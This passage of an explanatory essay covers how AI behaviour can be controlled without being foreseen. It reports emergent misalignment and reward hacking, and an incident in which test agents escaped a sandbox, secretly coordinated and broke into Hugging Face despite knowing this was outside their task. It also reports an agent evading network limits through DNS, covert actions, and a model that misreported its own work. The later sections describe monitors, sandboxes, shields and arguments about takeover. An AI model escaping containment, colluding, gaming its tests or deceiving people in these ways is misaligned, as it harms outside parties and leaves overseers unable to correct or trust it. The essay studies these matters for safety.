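GPT-4o almost never gave such answers without the extra training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect also disappeared when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. The effect therefore depends on both the flaws in the code and the context in which the model produces them.

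Other researchers have since found the effect with other kinds of training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports it in a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that mixing ordinary conversations into the harmful data mostly prevented the effect.

| Model and extra training | Misaligned answers |
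|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | Almost none |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, on selected questions | 20% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, on a larger set of questions | 5.9% |
| Models trained on bad medical or financial advice | 40% |
| OLMo 3 7B, none | Under 5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, wrong advice | Over 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, risky financial advice mixed with conversations | 18% |
| Five other combinations of model and bad advice, mixed with conversations | Negligible |

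The rows are based on different questions and different standards for what counts as misaligned, so small differences between them mean little. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a second network to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. They then strengthened or weakened the most promising ones. They called the most influential one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the versions trained on bad advice behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and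 that training on bad advice makes it more likely to answer as one of the nastier ones.

The explanation fits the later finding in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that the relevant pattern of activations is already in the model before any harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explaining the effect by treating models like people, and looks instead at how far the original model treats the training data and the later questions as similar. These accounts may be compatible, but researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects.

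Prediction has improved since the discovery. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before harmful training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The toxic persona feature also sometimes revealed a problem before the OpenAI team's ordinary tests did. But researchers could look for these warning signs only because they already knew what could go wrong.

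It is also unclear whether these models have acquired a malicious goal. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the same model sometimes responds nicely and sometimes maliciously, and called the models "not coherent". The CoinRun program ran to the right much more consistently than these models pursue any goal.

### "Grown, not crafted"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that people should expect results like these, because modern AI is "grown, not crafted". *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares training with natural selection. Selection gave squirrels an urge to hide nuts rather than an understanding of winter. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and in experiments they ignored leaks they could see but not hear. People evolved a taste for sugar because sweet food used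 to be nourishing, and they kept it after they invented sweets.

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Training strengthens whatever produces good scores soonest, which is often a simple urge and not the goal that the designers have in mind.
2. The training data often fits several goals. It does not clearly separate doing what helps people from doing what makes them say that they were helped.
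3. The difference shows only when the system has options that it did not have in training.
4. A system much more capable than people would have many such options.
5. It would therefore probably pursue something that its designers never intended, and people would suffer for it.

CoinRun supports the first three steps on a small scale. The second step also covers unambiguous cases. If designers reward a model whenever a user presses "thumbs up", and flattery earns more presses, then a model that flatters users is doing what the designers asked for. They have stated the objective badly, and a better reward might fix it.

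The strongest reply is that training usually does shape behaviour as its designers intend. GPT-4o almost never gave malicious answers until researchers trained it on harmful examples. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause malicious answers, and that 200 harmless examples were enough to stop them in a model trained on insecure code. Training can also carry over as intended. For example, a program trained with coins in the last fifth of a level learned to find coins anywhere. Unlike natural selection, designers can also notice a bad result, work out what the training left ambiguous and train the system again.

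This is good evidence about ordinary use, where designers can test a system on the kind of task it will do and correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with systems far more capable than today's, in situations that nobody has been able to test. The reply does weaken the last step of their argument. "Grown" fairly describes weights that nobody chose, but it does not follow that the result will be strange or harmful, since the same process also produces models that mostly do what people ask. Their argument is stronger as a warning that good behaviour in familiar situations is limited evidence of how a system will behave in unfamiliar ones.

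### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find a particular weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company ran the test in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model was responsible for much of the incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

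Some of the tasks were probably impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents given such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found a way to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems using login details already exposed online and weaknesses in the systems themselves.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. They published their findings through METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, many despite recognising that it was outside their assigned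 task.

The two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes them as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the software. But they believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have passed with the flags they had. Knowing exactly how the test awarded points would not have been enough to predict the attack, because it depended on a mistaken belief about the scoring.

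Both accounts fit agents that were trying to get a passing score. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But that goal does not explain why some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training that had rewarded the wrong thing. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training that led to the research model. The objective was badly stated, and what the model learned from it then appeared in a different setting, where hundreds of agents attacked another company together, although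 nobody had rewarded them for doing that.

In their outside investigation, Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier training or check the claims in OpenAI's report, and they had to rely on AI systems to analyse most of the material. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, but the investigators say they disclosed any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

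OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario". In a test it designed afterwards, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This supports the view that designers can shape behaviour in ordinary use, although the measurement is OpenAI's own.

OpenAI had not expected the agents to cooperate, but it had seen signs of trouble. In May, agents in training left messages for one another, and a team noticed some of them by the end of the month. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using shared software to communicate, and the staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity put that software out of service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for handling such incidents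 had not realised how much the agents were communicating.

Hugging Face had no warning that another company's test might become an attack on its systems. It announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected more suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, concluded the next day that this was probably connected to the break-in, and told Hugging Face. One of the outside investigators called the break-in "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

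## How behaviour can be controlled without being foreseen

Designers can control a system by fixing its exact action, limiting the actions it can take, or setting the result it works towards. Only the first requires someone to know in advance what the system will do. For example, a test environment with no route to the internet would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, even if nobody at OpenAI had imagined that agents might attempt one.

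### Fixed replies and approvals

An opening book such as Deep Blue's completely controls the engine's moves until the opponent plays something the book does not cover. It can also weaken the engine, because the engine plays a stored move without searching for a better one.

Designers of chatbots do something similar when they write a fixed reply, such as one giving the phone number of a crisis line to users who mention suicide. They know what the reply says, but they can't be sure it will appear when it should. A chess program can look up a position by exact match, but people can express the same thought in many ways, so the chatbot usually needs a second learned system to recognise messages that mention suicide. If that system misses one in 50 of these messages, the users who sent the missed ones don't get the phone number.

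Another way to control the action is to have a person approve it. Many programs that write code stop and ask before they run a command. The user only has to judge the command, not think of it. This works well when judging is easy, as when anyone who knows the system can see that a command would delete the customer database.

Having a person approve each of a system's actions works badly when the system is much better at the task than that person. Suppose a club player had to approve each of Stockfish's moves. She would veto some winning sacrifices because they looked like blunders and approve subtle mistakes because they looked normal. If she vetoed every move she didn't understand, Stockfish would play more like her. Approving moves also takes up time the system was supposed to save.

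### Why an engine cannot play an illegal move

Limits on the range of actions can hold however strong the system is. Let π(*s*) be the action a system chooses in situation *s*, and let *A*(*s*) be the set of actions its designers permit there. The guarantee they want is

$$\forall s:\ \pi(s) \in A(s)$$

In words, for every situation, the chosen action is one of the permitted ones. In AlphaZero's case *A*(*s*) is the set of legal moves. If the network gives each conceivable move *a* a score *z<sub>a</sub>*, the program can turn the scores into probabilities like this:

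$$p(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b \in A(s)} e^{z_b}} & \text{if } a \in A(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the scores alone would assign a probability of 60% to moving a bishop like a knight, 30% to a legal knight move and 10% to a legal pawn move. The program sets the probability of the illegal move to zero, and the other two become 75% and 25%.

The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and never plays a move with probability zero, so every move it plays is legal. This proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, the engine's strength or the move it will choose. It would hold even if training had produced a network that put 99.9% of the probability on illegal moves.

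Restricting an engine to legal moves works only if the code that lists those moves is correct, there is at least one legal move, and the engine has no other way to affect the game. The last condition failed in Palisade Research's experiment, where language models playing against Stockfish could also access the computer that ran the game.

Legality is a weak guarantee, because giving away a queen is legal. A designer could permit fewer moves, for instance by ruling out any that let the opponent give checkmate on the next move. With 30 legal moves and 30 replies to each, the program would need to check about 900 positions, which takes a fraction of a second. The designer could then prove that the engine never allows an immediate checkmate when it can avoid one. (If every move allows it, *A*(*s*) is empty and the program needs a fallback.) Checking whether a move lets the opponent force checkmate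 within ten moves is usually far beyond what a program can do.

Narrowing the range of allowed actions can also rule out the best one. A rule against giving up the queen would prevent many blunders, but the engine would miss every win that requires a queen sacrifice.

### Shields

A program that learns by trial and error will try harmful actions unless something stops it. In 2017 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed *shielding*, in which a separate program blocks every action that could lead to a forbidden state. This guarantees that the learning program avoids those states from the start of training, while leaving it free to choose among the remaining actions.

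A shield has to look ahead, because an action can make an accident unavoidable before the accident happens. Imagine a cart rolling towards a wall. Each second, its controller can raise the speed by one, keep it the same or lower it by one, and the cart then moves that many squares. The cart has five free squares in front of it and a speed of 2:

| Choice | New speed | Squares needed to stop | Shield |
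|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Blocks it |
| Keep the speed | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Allows it |
| Brake | 1 | 1 | Allows it |

If the cart accelerates, it moves three squares and has two left before the wall. But it can slow only to a speed of 2 and then 1, so it hits the wall two seconds later.

For more complicated systems, a program can find the dangerous states by working backwards, much as programmers build tablebases for chess:

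1. Mark every forbidden state, such as a crash, as unsafe.
2. Mark a state as unsafe if, whatever the system does, the environment could respond in a way that leads to an unsafe state.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

The shield then allows an action only if no possible response leads to an unsafe state. It can either give the learning program a list of permitted actions or replace any forbidden action the program chooses.

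The method requires a model of the environment that includes every danger. If the floor is wet and the brakes take twice as long to work as they do in the model, the proof no longer applies. Designers can make the model cautious, for example by assuming that the floor could be wet at any time, but then the shield also blocks safe actions, and the cart moves slowly on dry floors.

The designer must also be able to specify which states are forbidden. This is easy for a cart that must not touch a wall. But an AI agent that runs a company's website could damage other people's computers, leak private information or mislead a customer, and nobody has a complete list of such outcomes or a model that predicts when they will happen. Shields therefore suit lifts, robots in known buildings and games much better than open-ended work on the internet.

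### Sandboxes

Designers of AI agents mostly rely on a cruder limit called a *sandbox*, a sealed environment that restricts what a program can reach. The sandbox is meant to block all messages to the outside world, so designers don't try to decide which ones are harmful.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company changed its research systems after the Hugging Face attack. Each model runs with few privileges in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it from the real one. Further barriers cut the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to find gaps before a model in training does.

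The guarantee has the same form as the one for legal moves, but its assumptions are much harder to check. A few pages of rules define the legal moves in chess, while a modern computer system contains millions of lines of code, any of which might be a way out. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the agent used a weakness in DNS, the system that converts website names into internet addresses.

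OpenAI also monitors what agents do, so that it can respond when a barrier fails. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring the company had introduced by August. One part works like the probes researchers use on chess networks, checking the model's activations at every token for signs of trouble. It passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. When an alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security limit, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

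In the September incident, an alert reached OpenAI after 15 minutes, but according to Mint the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. Even a fast response would have come after the agent had reached the chatbot. Monitoring can limit the damage from an action nobody foresaw, but it cannot prevent the action, as a working sandbox can.

These limits have drawbacks. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The stricter rules also significantly delayed OpenAI's research, and many projects had to wait until staff moved them to secure systems. An agent without internet access is also less useful, so the company has to loosen the sandbox before customers can use the model for most work.

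### Setting the aim of a chess engine

Chess engines have settings that change the result they work towards without specifying any move. Stockfish has a skill level from 0 to 20. Below the maximum, the engine keeps several candidate moves and sometimes plays one that is not the best. Users can also ask for a particular Elo rating, and the program chooses the matching skill level. Someone who wants an even game can then more reliably get one, but the moves are harder to predict because the engine chooses partly at random.

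Other settings affect style. Older versions of Stockfish had one called *contempt*, which made the engine rate a draw slightly worse or better than an equal position. With high contempt, the engine plays against weaker opponents by avoiding exchanges that tend to lead to draws. The user doesn't know which exchanges it will avoid, and the engine scores fewer points if the opponent turns out not to be weaker.

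Designers can also change the rules of the game. In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, working with Vladimir Kramnik, trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine altered versions of chess. One version did not allow castling, another let players capture their own pieces, and a third counted stalemate as a win for the player who forces it. (Stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, is normally a draw.) AlphaZero learned to play all nine, so the researchers could study how each rule affected the game without first working out good strategy themselves.

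The method works well here because designers can state exactly what they want by changing the rules, and the system can learn it from millions of games of self-play. But each version had to be trained separately. If the researchers had changed only the rules used in the ordinary AlphaZero's search, it would have recognised a winning stalemate when the search reached one. When the stalemate was too far ahead for the search to reach, its network would still have treated the position as a likely draw.

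### Setting the aim of a language model

Nobody can define good behaviour for a language model as precisely as winning at chess, so developers describe it in words. OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its description a constitution. These documents include a requirement to be honest, for example, and guidance on what to do when a user's request conflicts with the instructions of the business running the service. Such a document affects a model only if developers train the model on it or include it in the model's instructions.

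A company's specification for a model can also fail to settle what the model should do. In October 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues published a test of 12 models from four companies, using more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as a business's profits and fairness to its customers. The models' responses differed significantly in over 70,000 cases. In many of these, the companies' specifications contradicted themselves or could be read in more than one way. Even if a company trained a model to follow such a specification perfectly, the specification would not determine the model's behaviour in those cases.

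Training can change behaviour a great deal when the instructions are clear. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to stop models from acting covertly, such as by hiding information from users or secretly doing a task badly. They wrote a short set of principles against this and trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about the principles before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

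Part of the roughly 30-fold reduction in covert actions may have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested. After the training, they said so more often in their reasoning, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely. The rate in real use could therefore be higher. Even a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 covert actions in a million situations like those in the tests.

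*Activation steering* changes the model's calculations while it is running. A researcher records the activations **h** at one layer for texts that have some property, such as politeness, and for texts that lack it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a list of numbers **v**, and the researcher then adds a multiple of it whenever the model writes:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

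A larger α has a stronger effect, but if α is too large, the text stops making sense. Sandmann and colleagues used this kind of change to make Leela's network play more boldly.

In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues compared several ways of steering two small open models. Each model had to follow an instruction while working in a given concept, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the instructions scored about 0.9 on average. Adding the difference between the model's average activations with and without the concept scored about 0.24, and using features from a second network, similar to the method that found GPT-4o's toxic persona, scored under 0.2. For ordinary purposes, then, a written request controlled these models better than direct changes to their activations. The test was about topics and styles more than safety, so it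 is weak evidence about whether steering could suppress a harmful aim.

Developers sometimes have to trade one aim off against another. GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI planned to release in October 2026, was less likely than its predecessor to give up when a task became difficult. Mint reports that it also carried on without asking users for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI had succeeded in making the model more persistent, but persistence also contributes to agents exceeding their instructions.

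OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole tasks before allowing limited use again. Deep Blue's team had corrected the chess computer's bad moves in much the same way.

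### Approving a system whose actions nobody can list

Before designers let a system work on a broad task, they have to decide whether to trust it without knowing what it will do. Arbital calls this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*. Deep Blue's programmers reasoned this way when they concluded from how their program searched that it was trying to win.

The problem also arises when an AI system designs its own successor. Vinge's principle implies that the system must approve the design without knowing the successor's exact observations, internal state or actions. Arbital states this as a rule that the successor's actions may appear only inside *quantifiers*, such as "for every action". The guarantee about legal moves has this form because it covers every move the engine might choose without naming any.

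A similar guarantee about aims is harder to prove. Suppose a system, the parent, wants to build a successor that acts only after proving that its action is good. The parent can reason as follows:

1. For every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, it has proved that *b* is good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes is good.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that the parent cannot generally take the second step if it and the successor use the same rules of proof. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. A consistent system of proof that includes arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The parent doesn't know which action the successor will take, so it can't prove in advance that the action is good.

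The parent could trust a successor that uses weaker rules, but that successor's own successor would need still weaker rules, and eventually the rules would be too weak to be useful. People can still approve an AI system despite the theorem, because they rely on strong evidence more often than on proof. But the theorem shows that even an ideal reasoner would find it difficult to trust a system as capable as itself.

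Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that designers of general AI must "verify what the system is trying to do" because the system itself has to work out the consequences of its actions. The rules of chess define which moves are legal, but no simple description covers the actions that are safe across thousands of different situations, including some that no person has ever faced. Designers can therefore only require that whatever the system does will not harm people.

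Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that it sounds strange to call a design safe without knowing how it will behave. They imagine an engineer who has no idea whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or float on helium, but assures everyone that the design is very safe. To justify that confidence, the engineer would need a test that only safe designs pass. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn that AI researchers have often relied on hope instead of such tests.

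The argument is persuasive for a system with a broad task and few restrictions. But checking the aim is not enough, because a system can have the right aim and still fail, as KataGo did. Designers can also use both methods at once, for example by cutting a system off from the internet while they look for evidence about its aim. For systems whose aims come from training, that evidence is still poor. The studies of chess networks, for example, did not look for unknown goals.

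### Whether anyone can control advanced AI

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He distinguishes capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivational control, which gives it a desire not to cause harm. These roughly match control of a system's range of behaviour and control of its aim. He considers capability limits temporary at best, because a superintelligent system would eventually get around them.

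He uses the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Needs no order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them |

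A self-driving car that follows orders literally is under the passenger's control but is dangerous. One that acts on its own judgment of what is best for the passenger may be safe, but the passenger no longer decides where to go. Yampolskiy concludes that people give up control as they gain safety, and that no balance between the two provides enough of both. He also argues that explicit control is contradictory, because a system ordered to disobey can't obey the order.

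The order to disobey shows only that no system can follow every order anyone might give, which is also true of employees and calculators. The four cars show a real trade-off, but the second car seems both safe and controlled enough for most passengers. Yampolskiy would answer that we can't accept the small failures we tolerate in a car from a system that could cause human extinction. He analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later work. He says that a program for noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". We therefore can't infer from his conclusion how far people can control the systems between these extremes, which include every system that exists today.

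His better point is that researchers should establish that people can control a superintelligence before assuming it, since nobody has shown this even in principle. He quotes Yudkowsky's objection that calling the task impossible is a claim about every design anyone could ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the narrower claim that present methods cannot set the aim of a superintelligence. They do not claim that no method ever could. They argue that AI is "grown, not crafted", and they stress that designers would have only one chance. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if a system were powerful enough to take over, nobody could correct it after its first serious failure. Tests on weaker systems would not fully match the situation that mattered. They conclude that governments should stop the development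 of more capable AI.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope took the opposite view in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argue that people have far more control over a neural network than over anything else that thinks. Parents and teachers can influence a child only through what the child sees and hears, and most children still grow up with tolerable values. Developers can read and change every weight in a network, test the network in thousands of invented situations and undo any change they dislike. Belrose and Pope also expect training to remove a secret plot, because training adjusts the whole network and the plot would use up capacity that could improve performance. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

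The results on covert actions support them, since a short text and some training removed most of the behaviour. But designers can be able to change every weight without knowing which change to make, and OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded cheating in training before the Hugging Face attack. Training also removes a secret plot only if the plot lowers the system's score, and it would lower the score very little if the system behaved well whenever it might be caught.

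Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this debate is too much about the inside of the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that an AI system becomes dangerous through the power people give it. Organisations rarely let a new technology make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. Companies can limit a system's access, monitor and audit its work, and install automatic cut-offs, as they already do with other software and machinery. These measures work even if nobody understands the model, and people can deny a system access even if it is cleverer than they are.

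This fits much ordinary business, where designers introduce systems gradually. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because nobody had given the agents access to the systems they broke into. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack was stopped, that OpenAI then strengthened its institutions, and that societies usually make technology safer this way. Yudkowsky and Soares would say this process works only while the failures are small enough to survive.

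The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people will still be able to notice and correct mistakes in much more capable systems. Evidence from today's systems favours Belrose and Pope on how much training can achieve, and Narayanan and Kapoor on the value of ordinary precautions. But it can't settle the question for systems that could prevent correction, because no current system has been able to do that.

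### Safety cases and the release that OpenAI shelved

When designers can't list a system's actions, they can write down why they believe it is safe and let others look for mistakes in the argument. Other industries call such a document a *safety case*. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

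On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company hopes this documentation will eventually be as good as safety cases, but acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Each generation of models can bring new abilities and new kinds of behaviour.

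The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set limits at which training must stop. The programs that score a model should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning, because the model could otherwise learn to hide bad intentions from anyone reading it. Developers should store records where agents can't alter them and use monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how companies use a model after training.

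The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's guidelines also list its research lead, head of safety and chief scientist as the people who should approve a run. He would add the board and some technical staff. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but would not make a convincing safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a barrier stops it. That would help designers learn a system's aim, since a blocked escape attempt reveals as much about the aim as a successful one.

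OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes giving users a false account of what it had done, and worse at staying within what they had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to thezvi, OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same starting point.

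OpenAI could decide to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra without predicting what it would do for any particular customer, because tests showed that it broke certain rules more often than the previous model. But such a decision depends on the tests catching the failures that matter, and the July report had described a model whose failures appeared only once people began to use it.

OpenAI's November account describes several forms of protection, meant to prevent disaster if one fails. The company depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's aim. As the model moves to employees and then to customers, it gets more access, and its alignment matters more. Each stage must pass a safety review. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

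Outsiders have begun to check some of these claims. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
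2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

This is close to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked for, a check on what the system is trying to do. The first three claims could be true of a model that behaves badly only in situations nobody has tested, so the fourth is especially important. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In thezvi's view, the arrangement also falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

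On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their reason, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, was that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Their view is close to Yampolskiy's, although they would let the limits rise as safety methods improve, and he doubts that any method will be good enough.

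Chess engines are already far beyond their designers' understanding of the game and still cannot make an illegal move, which is some evidence against the general claim. But an engine can affect the world only through its moves. People may lose control of a more general system because they can't tell which of its actions are harmful, and in that case neither a list of permitted actions nor a person's approval would help much.

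NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. To pass the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found this harder as models become more capable.

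The measure has weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.
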